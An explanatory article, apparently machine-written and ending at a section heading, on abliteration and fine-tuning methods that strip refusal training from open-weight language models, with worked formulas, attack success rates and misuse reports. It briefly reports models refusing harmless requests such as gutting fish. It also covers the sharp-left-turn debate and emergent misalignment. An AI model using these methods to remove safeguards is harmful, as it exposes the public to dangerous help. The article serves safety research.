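# Abliteration and Cheap Safety Removal: Does Simple Mean Shallow?

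## How safety is trained into a model, and the argument about its low cost

Abliteration is the popular name for an edit that stops a language model from refusing requests. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and the models behind chat applications refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for building a bomb. Developers add this behaviour with a small amount of training compared with the rest of the model's training. Anyone who has a copy of the model can remove it at little cost.

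Researchers disagree about what the ease of removal shows. Some take it as evidence that present safety training is superficial, and expect it to fail in situations unlike those the model trained on. Others think human values are simple enough for a model to learn almost incidentally, and so should generalize (keep producing the intended behaviour on inputs unlike those in training) at least as well as its skills do.

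### Pretraining, post-training and refusals

A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers tune these numbers until the model is good at predicting very large amounts of text, one fragment (a token) at a time. The resulting model can continue almost any text. It also learns grammar, chemistry, gossip and many moral opinions, because people write about them. It is not yet an assistant, and may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions.

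Safety is trained into a model during post-training, the shorter, later stage of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, describes the standard recipe, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on examples of good replies. They then collect comparisons between pairs of replies and use them to train a reward model, a scoring program that predicts which reply people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. One variant, direct preference optimization, learns from the preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. In another, constitutional AI, a model writes critiques or preferences under principles that people have drafted.

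A model learns to refuse requests in this second stage. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues give the stock example of a user who asks how to make a bomb and a model that replies that it cannot help. If the same user asks how to bake bread, the model supplies a recipe. Models do not always refuse the requests that a sensible person would. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, declined to explain how to gut a fish on the ground that the activity was not appropriate or ethical, according to *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Declining a request is also different from recognizing that it is harmful, and a model could in principle do either without the other.

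Many companies keep their models on their own servers, where users can send requests and read replies but cannot access the parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, inspect and change the model.

Researchers look inside a model by examining its activations. As the model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a large model this list is thousands of numbers long, and researchers can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some concept or behaviour varies. If *r* is a direction of length one and *x* is an activation, their dot product, *r*₁*x*₁ + *r*₂*x*₂ + …, gives how far *x* lies along *r*. If this number is high whenever the model goes on to refuse and low whenever it goes on to answer,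 *r* is a candidate for a refusal direction. Researchers can test it by changing the activations along *r* and checking whether the behaviour changes. A behaviour is low-dimensional when one or a few of the thousands of available directions capture it.

### Millidge's case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, made the hopeful argument in a 2024 essay. He started from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on RLHF, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the language model it scores. Much writing on AI risk assumes the reverse, that a system's skills will generalize further than the values its makers gave it. Millidge came to believe that the conjecture holds well beyond reward models.

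By alignment, Millidge mostly means the ability to judge outcomes as people would, and by capabilities, the ability to bring outcomes about. He argues that judging is easier than acting. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and theoretical computer science has many results of that form. Most people can tell at once whether an imagined situation would be good, but have far more trouble working out how to reach it. Millidge also points to small children, who know what they want and when things have gone wrong long before they can do much about either. Uncertainty is also easier for a judge to handle, because a judge can assume the worst and usually lose little by it, whereas an agent has to explore and guard against its uncertainty in just the right way.

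Millidge's engineering evidence is the size of reward models. The part that does the scoring is often a small network, or even a single linear layer, attached to a large language model's internal states, and developers seldom put much effort into training it. A single linear layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the activation's components, which measures how far the activation lies along one direction. If such a small addition is enough, most of what the scoring requires must already be in the large model. Millidge attributes this to pretraining. People love to discuss values, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns a good deal about their values, with almost no extra effort.

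Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, restates the point with an example in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes making one. So if people can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do.

Millidge does not claim the problem is solved. Somebody still has to decide which values an AI should have. He admits he does not fully understand how training puts values into an agent that acts partly by planning and partly by something closer to habit. A reward model that scores ordinary cases accurately can still contain errors, which a language model trained hard against it may learn to exploit.

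### The claim that capabilities generalize further

Millidge was answering a view held mainly by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who both set it out in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects that some AI system will at some point begin to perform well far outside its training data. At the same time, he writes, "its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow, and to fail to generalize". He calls this event the sharp left turn.

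Soares models this on human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led our ancestors to leave more descendants, such as hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to understand reproductive fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms. Soares then imagines a company that successfully trains its systems to accept being shut down, limit their side effects and answer moral dilemmas correctly. In this scenario, after the leap in capability, the systems are still good at forming accurate beliefs but no longer accept being shut down.

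Soares explains the asymmetry by arguing that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training on almost anything makes a system more competent. Training leaves open what the system uses that competence for, and nothing pushes its aims towards human preferences with comparable force. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs because they produce false predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that fits the training signal on every tested case and departs from it elsewhere. He adds that a relatively simple core structure explains why intelligent systems work at all, and that alignment has no such core.

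Yudkowsky and Millidge both expect whatever is simpler to generalize further, but they disagree about which is simpler, competence or human values.

Byrnes thinks optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether an AI's motivation to be helpful or obedient would be robust. Optimists say that a robust motivation of this kind can guide an AI through a very wide range of situations. Pessimists question whether the motivation would survive in an AI that keeps generating new ideas and new options for itself and revising its picture of the world. Byrnes leans towards the pessimists. He also held, in early 2025, that no existing AI generated ideas and revised its views in this way to any appreciable degree, so observing existing models could not resolve the dispute. Soares similarly thinks that a model learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions is not much evidence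 either way.

### The argument from low cost, in five steps

Refusals seem to offer a way around this impasse, because people can now measure how many directions they occupy and how much effort it takes to add or remove them. The argument from these measurements to a conclusion about alignment goes as follows.

1. Safety occupies few of the dimensions in which a model represents text.
2. It is therefore cheap to instil.
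3. What is cheap to instil is cheap to remove.
4. What is cheap to remove is shallow.
5. What is shallow will not generalize.

Cost here means data, computation and access to the model. The argument is that simplicity implies poor generalization, while Millidge and Yudkowsky both infer the opposite.

This argument is also a reconstruction. Its parts come from works by different authors with different purposes, including some papers that use edited models directly as evidence, but none of these works contains the whole argument.

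The opening claim draws on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the full paper by Arditi and colleagues, which reports finding one direction that governs refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models. The inference from few dimensions to low cost draws on a second paper. *Can Language Models Safeguard Themselves, Instantly and For Free?* (2024) acknowledges that fitting a model to a new safety scenario normally takes a lot of preference data and computing power, and proposes a method, AlignEZ, that skips the training. AlignEZ has the model generate its own preference data, uses those data to pick out small sets of directions, and strengthens or weakens the model's representations along them while it runs. The paper describes the result as nearly cost-free.

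*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) comes closest to explicitly stating the third step, that safety is easy to remove because it takes little effort to instill. Reviewing earlier work, the paper describes as a recurring finding that alignment is "thin", since training on a thousand well-chosen examples recovers most of it and further training easily undoes the safety part. The website for Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same observation about character, saying that light tuning can produce a model that professes virtue or one that professes vice, depending on the direction of the tuning.

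A simpler argument attributes easy removal to how concentrated safety is within the model, so the cost of training need not matter. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) suggests that training which teaches only explicit styles of refusal may concentrate safety in a few steerable directions, making it an attractive target for an edit. The paper studies the alternative of building safety into pretraining through the choice of data, which might spread the relevant cues across many more dimensions and make them harder to erase.

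The most explicit support for inferring that safety is shallow because it is easy to remove comes from work on edited models. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) applied abliteration, among other attacks, to models with defences meant to survive tampering, and concluded that such defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". *EvalSafetyGap* puts the underlying idea more cautiously in its shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some kinds of post-training change a model's visible behaviour, including refusals, more readily than they change its broader knowledge and reasoning. It counts the suppression of refusals by targeted edits as evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular in the models tested, but warns against concluding that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

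Soares is the natural source for the last step, since he puts shallowness and failure to generalize in one sentence. But he wrote two years before Arditi and colleagues published the refusal direction, and he argues from the history of human evolution and the incentives of very capable agents, not from the removal of refusals. He also uses "shallow" to describe values that look sound under familiar conditions and fail under new ones, whereas in the shallow alignment hypothesis the word describes how little post-training changed inside the model. The five-step argument has to infer from that small change that the model's values will fail under new conditions.

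### One direction as one general concept

The argument starts from the fact that safety occupies few dimensions, but this fact can also support the opposite conclusion. If a model had learned to refuse requests about bombs, fraud and poisons as three unrelated habits, we would expect to find several directions, and deleting one should leave the other habits alone. If a single direction governs all three, a likely reason is that the model applies one general concept to every case, including cases missing from the training data. Compactness would then be a sign of good generalization, though relying on one concept would also let a single edit remove every refusal at once.

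As applied to refusals, this reading is also a reconstruction, and its nearest defenders argue from a different experiment. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or declared that AI should enslave humans, even on prompts unrelated to programming. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), including one from Yudkowsky, who thought the result was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that very different good things, from secure code to decent advice, had become entangled in a "central preference vector", so that training a model against one also trains it against the others. He labelled this extremely speculative and said it did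 not change where he expects powerful AI to end up.

Soligo (2025) compared models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, bad medical advice or extreme sports. The directions associated with misbehaviour in these models were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Deleting a direction found in one model re-aligned models trained on different data. This is the same kind of operation as abliteration, except that it removes misbehaviour instead of refusal. Soligo also found that models can learn a narrow fault, such as giving bad medical advice, without becoming generally misaligned, so it remains unclear why ordinary training consistently produces general misalignment.

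This may not carry over to refusals, because a direction for good and bad conduct in general need not be the direction for declining requests. Mowshowitz considers the refusal result consistent with emergent misalignment, but denies that anyone could have predicted one from the other.

Soares and Yudkowsky have since answered the hopeful reading on their book's website, where they call the correlation among good behaviours a positive update, "albeit a minor one". They doubt that the direction in question represents goodness, because many things usually accompany goodness but differ from it in important cases. A model's version might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They also object that a model could contain even a flawless concept of goodness without that concept driving what it does, and that present models slip easily from one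 persona to another. They want to know about the machinery that selects the persona.

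## The refusal direction and what happens when it is removed

The claim that safety occupies few dimensions rests mainly on experiments by Arditi and colleagues in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Deleting the refusal direction made chat models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

### Finding the direction

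The method, difference in means, is simple arithmetic. Researchers average the activations at some layer over a batch of harmful requests, do the same for a batch of harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. Differences between individual requests, such as topic or length, tend to average out, so the result mostly reflects what sets the two batches apart.

Suppose that activations had three components instead of thousands, and that they averaged (4, 5, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a direction of length one.

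The averages alone cannot show that the direction affects the model's replies. Harmful requests may differ from harmless ones in tone and vocabulary as well as in harm, and the activations could reflect any of these differences without affecting the replies. Arditi and colleagues therefore changed the activations and observed the effect on the replies. For each model, they computed many candidate directions and kept the one that best turned refusal on and off in a trial set of requests while otherwise disturbing the model least. They call this the refusal direction, but they chose it for its effects and concede that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a neat name.

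They induced refusal by adding the whole difference between the two averages to the activations of a harmless request. In the example, the activation *x* = (2, 1, 2) has a dot product of 2 with *r*, so it lies 2 units along the direction. Adding the difference, (3, 4, 0), gives (5, 5, 2), which lies 7 units along it. This moves the request towards the region where harmful requests normally fall. On 100 harmless instructions, models that ordinarily answered began to refuse. Google's Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous and strain the body.

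### Deleting it

Deletion works by finding out how far an activation lies along *r* and subtracting exactly that much:

*x*′ = *x* − *r*(*r*·*x*)

For the same activation, the steps are:

- *r*·*x* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2
- *r*(*r*·*x*) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0)
- *x*′ = (2, 1, 2) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2)

The dot product with *r* is now 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0 × 2 = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing is left along *r*. The third component is still 2 because the third component of *r* is 0. In general, the operation doesn't change anything the model represents at right angles to *r*, which is why an edit that stops refusals might preserve the model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry.

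Adding the direction at a single layer was enough to cause refusals. To delete it, the researchers applied the formula at every layer and token, so that no later layer could write the direction back in.

The deletion can also be made permanent by applying the same subtraction to the weight matrices that each part of the model uses to compute its contribution to the activation. Afterwards, no part of the model can add anything along *r*. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, so the results for one hold for the other. But the permanent version produces an ordinary set of weights that its maker can share, and whoever runs it needs no special software or knowledge of how the edit works.

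Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5 in computing. The edit requires no further training, and it uses examples of harmful requests but not of harmful answers. It later became popularly known as "abliteration", which the law firm Akerman explains in a client alert as a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

### What the edit did to 13 models

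The 13 chat models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Some developers had used preference comparisons to train their models to refuse, and others had only fine-tuned on examples of good replies, yet a single direction controlled refusal in both groups of models.

Arditi and colleagues first tested the deletion on 100 harmful requests that they had not used to find the direction. They scored each reply in two ways. The first score checked for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". A reply without such a phrase could be harmful or merely incoherent, so for the second score a separate model, trained to detect harmful content, classified the reply as safe or unsafe. The unedited models refused nearly every request. After the deletion, refusals dropped and unsafe replies became common.

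A second test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for comparing attacks. It measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that a judge model classifies as answered harmfully. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. Anyone who holds the weights can leave this prompt out, so the researchers tested the edited models with and without it.

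| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The system prompt hardly mattered for the Qwen models but had a large effect on Llama 2. With the prompt in place, the two larger Llama 2 models gave a harmful answer to fewer than one request in ten. Llama 2's default prompt spells out safety rules while Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that this difference in wording does not fully account for the gap. The two families may also respond differently to instructions in the system prompt.

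The lower attack success rates with the system prompt say little about the security of open-weight models, because an attacker will drop the prompt. They are more useful as evidence of how refusal works. If one direction were the only thing preventing harmful answers, a few written rules should not protect a model that can no longer represent that direction, yet in Llama 2 they evidently did to a large extent. The attack success rate counts harmful answers, not refusals, so some of the failed attacks may have produced evasive or useless replies. Even so, the result suggests that Llama 2 had another way of reaching a safe reply. Even without the system prompt, between a fifth and two fifths of the requests still got no answer that the judge counted as harmful after the edit.

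### Effects on capability and truthfulness

Arditi and colleagues checked whether the edit had damaged the models' other abilities by giving the edited models standard tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). An edit that stopped refusals by damaging the whole model would be of little use and would reveal little about how the model stores refusal. For the largest model in each of the five families, no score moved by more than 1.5 points, and several rose slightly. Across all the models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had changes too large to attribute to sampling error at the 99% level.

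Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of those models. Earlier work found a similar drop after fine-tuning to remove refusals. The test has categories for misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models tend to refuse. A model that pushes back less may well score lower on such questions without having lost any knowledge, so the drop is weak evidence that the edit damages honesty in general.

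These figures are averages over multiple-choice and short-answer tests, and the researchers consider every available measure of a chat model's coherence flawed. They describe the paper as a proof that such a direction exists, not a careful study of how best to find it. They also warn that larger, proprietary or future models might behave differently.

### Whether newer models resist better

By 2026 some people who make these edits thought the original technique was failing. The developer of a rival method wrote that on the latest generation of models directional ablation "tends to be woefully inadequate". If so, model developers might have made refusals harder to remove, deliberately or not. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested the claim by comparing older and newer releases from the same developers.

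Young used four pairs of models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, and a fifth pair of smaller Qwen models. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. He edited every model with three methods that delete one or more directions, and the small pair with a fourth method of this kind. He also used the rival method, which uses no directions and adjusts the weights until the model processes harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones.

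For each edit, an automated search tried 100 versions and chose the one that left the fewest refusals without changing the model's replies to harmless requests by more than a set amount. Young then tested the chosen models on 972 harmful requests that the search had not used, and counted the refusals with WildGuard, a model trained to recognize them. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

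| Older and newer release | Unedited | After deleting directions (average of methods) | After the rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

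After the direction-based edits, the newer releases retained anywhere from 1 point less refusal than their predecessors to 37 points more, so removal did not become uniformly harder. The rival method became much less effective on the newer large Qwen model and much more effective on the newer Gemma.

Some of these results look different after accounting for how often the unedited models refused. The newer Qwen and Mistral models refused more requests before editing, so it is unsurprising that the newer Qwen models would also refuse more afterwards. When Young subtracts this initial difference, the increase after direction-based removal roughly disappears in both Qwen pairs, and the newer Mistral model shows a larger loss of refusals than the older one. OLMo is the exception, because its two releases refused almost equally often before the edits but were 37 points apart afterwards.

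The choice of method often mattered more than the age of the model. Unedited, Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of the requests. The plainest direction-based edit lowered that only to 74.3%, while a refined version that also deletes a single direction lowered it to 14.0%. On Gemma-4-31B, the plain edit did not reduce refusals (90.1%, against 89.3% for the original), but the rival method cut them to 0.6%. Someone who tried only one of these methods on Gemma 4 could have concluded either that its refusals were impossible to remove or that removing them was very easy. For each of the five newer models, at least one method cut refusals from between 74% and 90% to 18% or less.

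Young did not establish why the newer OLMo model resisted the deletion of directions, and he did not measure either of two possible explanations. The model's refusals may occupy more dimensions than its predecessor's, or later layers may compensate for what the edit removes, as other researchers have observed when they disable parts of a model.

He did test an explanation unrelated to safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output before adding it to the activation, so part of a deleted direction still reaches the activation. An edit that corrects for this rescaling removed more refusals from all four models, including a further 19.9 points from Gemma-4-31B. However, it left the two OLMo releases 57 points apart, so the rescaling cannot be the main reason for that gap.

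The corrected edit also lowered Gemma-4-31B's average score across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming by 21.4 points, and the older OLMo model's by 8.1. Some models and variants of the technique may therefore lose more than the small amounts that Arditi and colleagues measured in 2024.

### How far to trust the comparison

Young edited each of the larger models only once with each method, and the automated search partly depends on chance. To measure this effect, he repeated the ten edits of the small pair from a different random start. The refusal rate for a given edit had a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the larger models vary as much, a gap of up to 26 points between two single edits could easily be due to chance. Young modelled this variation in two ways, and the OLMo increase was the only one in the table that was distinguishable from zero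 under both.

The results also depended on the mix of requests. Young compiled 200 of the 972 himself, all asking for malicious code, and took the rest from four public collections. Gemma's small increase after direction-based removal came entirely from the code requests, on which the newer model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one. On the public collections it kept 7 points less, so a study using only those would have reached the opposite conclusion about Gemma. For OLMo, the increase appeared in both sources, but most of it came from the public collections.

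These rates all depend on an automatic judge, WildGuard. In earlier work its labels agreed moderately well with human labels (a score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but nobody has compared the two on replies from edited models. Those models can produce strange replies that neither refuse nor help, and a judge trained on normal models may mislabel them. Counting stock phrases isn't a safe substitute, because over the opening part of each reply the counts matched WildGuard on average but were 7 points higher or lower for a typical edited model.

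The most important limit is that Young measured "harder" by the refusals that remain after a fixed amount of searching, which is not the same as the difficulty facing a person with more time or a better method. He also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than his own best edit of the same model. The refusal rates were 1.4% against his 14.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.7% against his 10.8% for Olmo-3.1-32B, the one model with solid evidence of added resistance. The four models' average scores on the capability tests stayed within a point of the originals. So whatever made Olmo 3.1 resistant to the deletion of directions gave it little protection against people who could use any method they liked.

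A model that rarely refuses may still give incompetent help. Young cites an evaluation in which deleting a direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on the security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. After the edit, the model attempts tasks it previously declined, but how well it does them depends on the abilities it already had.

### From an experiment to a product

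Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that abliterated models outnumbered those on the site whose guardrails had been removed in other ways. The report attributes the growth partly to software that automates the edit. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that work that once required a senior data scientist could now be done on a laptop costing about $400.

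Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 tagged as abliterated or uncensored, or with the name of one removal tool. This count includes models altered by means other than abliteration, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth from May to July.

Neither count measures how many people use the models or what they use them for, since the models run on users' own computers, where the original developers can't see them. Evidence of misuse is so far anecdotal. WXXI News mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who asked how to get past a model's guardrails to make scam calls. It also mentions legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks.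 The developer of a popular removal tool defends it by arguing that AI is a tool for retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that a handful of large companies should not decide what everyone may ask.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, ran a pilot benchmark of the help that models give to people preparing an attack. *Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026 in CTC Sentinel by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that almost a third of the responses provided meaningful help even though the models had guardrails. In the abliterated models, guardrails were almost completely absent (CTC Sentinel, 2026). According to the article, guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models, so releasing one could be a mistake nobody can undo. Young's results fit that judgement, though he tested only ten models, none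 with more than 32 billion parameters.

Much larger models have since lost their refusals too. In September 2026 Anthropic examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Stokel-Walker reports that it produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either. In October the site took down one edited model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but left similar ones up.

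In the same month as Anthropic's tests, a Palo Alto startup began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusal mechanism deleted. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes the company's claim that the original model's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". Arditi and colleagues found roughly the same for their models, but Young measured losses on Gemma 4, so the claim needs checking for each model. The company says its models still will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

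Customers send their requests through a web browser or a programming interface, so they don't need the hardware to run a large model or the skill to edit one. According to SC Media's brief on the launch (2026), the company argues that defenders of computer systems must be able to reproduce what attackers do. It offers customers a moderation layer to set their own limits, but had not yet introduced robust checks on who its customers are.

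## Losing refusals after a few steps of fine-tuning

Deleting a direction is a targeted edit that requires first finding where refusal lies in the model's activations. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, doesn't require this search. It can remove refusals with about as little effort, and sometimes does so when nobody intended it.

In each training step, the computer takes a few examples and works out how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the desired replies. The list of these effects is called the gradient. It then moves every weight slightly in whichever direction makes the desired replies more likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every request, a step taken for one example also changes its replies to others. Let *g*₁ be the gradient for the training example and *g*₂ the gradient for complying with some unrelated request.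 A small step of size *η* then changes the log-probability of complying with the unrelated request by about

*η*(*g*₁·*g*₂)

If the dot product is positive, training on the first request makes the model more likely to comply with the second. If a model uses largely the same weights to refuse requests about fraud and requests about poisons, the two gradients will point in similar directions, and training on fraud examples will also weaken refusals about poisons. Researchers can't determine from the formula whether two topics share weights in a real model, so they have to train on one topic and test on others.

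Unlike directional ablation, fine-tuning requires gradient steps, and it usually needs answers to imitate, or at least a way to score the model's answers. It also works on some models whose weights are private, because several companies let customers upload examples and train the model on them.

### Ten harmful examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They could train GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then gave each model 330 new harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of replies that received a 5.

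| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Ten examples could hardly have covered all 11 categories, so the models must have learned something more general than ten answers. Llama 2's training on these examples took only five gradient steps.

OpenAI screened customers' training data at the time, but this did not stop any of these runs. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the models to put obedience first, and GPT-4 flagged none of them. After this training, when test requests were framed the same way as the examples, up to 87.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and 72.1% of Llama 2's were harmful.

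Qi and colleagues take the small number of fine-tuning steps as a sign that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. This inference is the fourth step of the argument from low cost. But the fine-tuning in these experiments directly trained the model not to refuse. The results show that refusals do not withstand such deliberate training, which leaves open whether they would fail in an unfamiliar situation where nobody was trying to remove them.

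### From $200 to a few minutes

The same method soon worked on much larger models. Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024), in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. With one graphics processor and a budget under $200, they reduced the refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. The model kept its scores on two general ability tests.

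By July 2024 the price had fallen to a few dollars. In *Badllama 3*, a report from Palisade Research, Volkov (2024) put standard fine-tuning at 5 minutes and less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and at 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Arditi and colleagues estimated a similar cost, $5, for deleting a direction from a model of the larger size. Volkov's headline times are shorter, at 1 minute and 30 minutes, but he reached them after also testing newer methods, including directional ablation, so they can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

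Volkov reports that the processing time needed to remove a model's refusals fell from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The models, hardware and tests also changed over those years, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the general direction is hard to doubt. He credits more efficient training methods. Companies use the same methods to adapt models to new tasks, so improvements in ordinary customization have also made refusals quicker to remove.

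His success rates measure how often a model attempted an answer, good or bad, and he judged the quality of the harmful replies only by eye. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a common benchmark for safety under fine-tuning and other tampering, which should make such results easier to compare.

### A single training prompt

Fine-tuning can remove refusals with fewer than ten examples. In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that a single request, with no answer attached, was enough to remove refusals from 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used a fairly mild request for a fake news article. The model being trained wrote its own answers, a second model graded them, and training reinforced the ones that carried out the request most fully. This is much like the reinforcement learning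 that developers use to make models safer, with the reward reversed.

The effect spread far beyond fake news. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B originally gave a harmful answer to 13% of the requests in Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harm. After training on the one request, it did so for 93% of them, and for at least 60% in every category. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses safety behaviour that all the categories share. We would expect this result if a model refuses many kinds of request by one general mechanism.

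Each method's score is the model's attack success rate multiplied by the share of its general ability that survived. Training on the single prompt averaged 79%, and publicly available abliterated versions of the models averaged 69%. The gap depends heavily on the benchmark. For GPT-OSS-20B, the abliterated version had the higher attack success rate on three of the five safety benchmarks, but a much lower one on Sorry-Bench (70%, against 93%) and on StrongREJECT (18%, against 46%), which is designed to give little credit for empty answers.

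Training on the single prompt also lowered a model's ratings of how harmful requests were. Russinovich and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 12B rate 100 requests from 0 to 9 before and after the training. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the 100 requests received a lower rating. A rating is itself a reply, so the model may have learned to describe requests as milder without representing them any differently.

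The effect spread less to other categories in a model that generates images. Training it on 200 sexual prompts raised the rate of harmful images in that category from 56% to nearly 90%, but had smaller and less consistent effects on violent and disturbing images. Russinovich and colleagues think a text model already knows from pretraining how to answer most harmful requests, so removing refusals exposes that knowledge, while an image model may never have learned to draw some of the harmful content. If they are right, a few steps of training can have such broad effects only because the model already has the knowledge it needs.

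In its own account of the study, Microsoft says that current alignment methods meaningfully reduce harmful output in many real deployments. It recommends retesting a model's safety whenever someone adapts it.

### Losing refusals by accident

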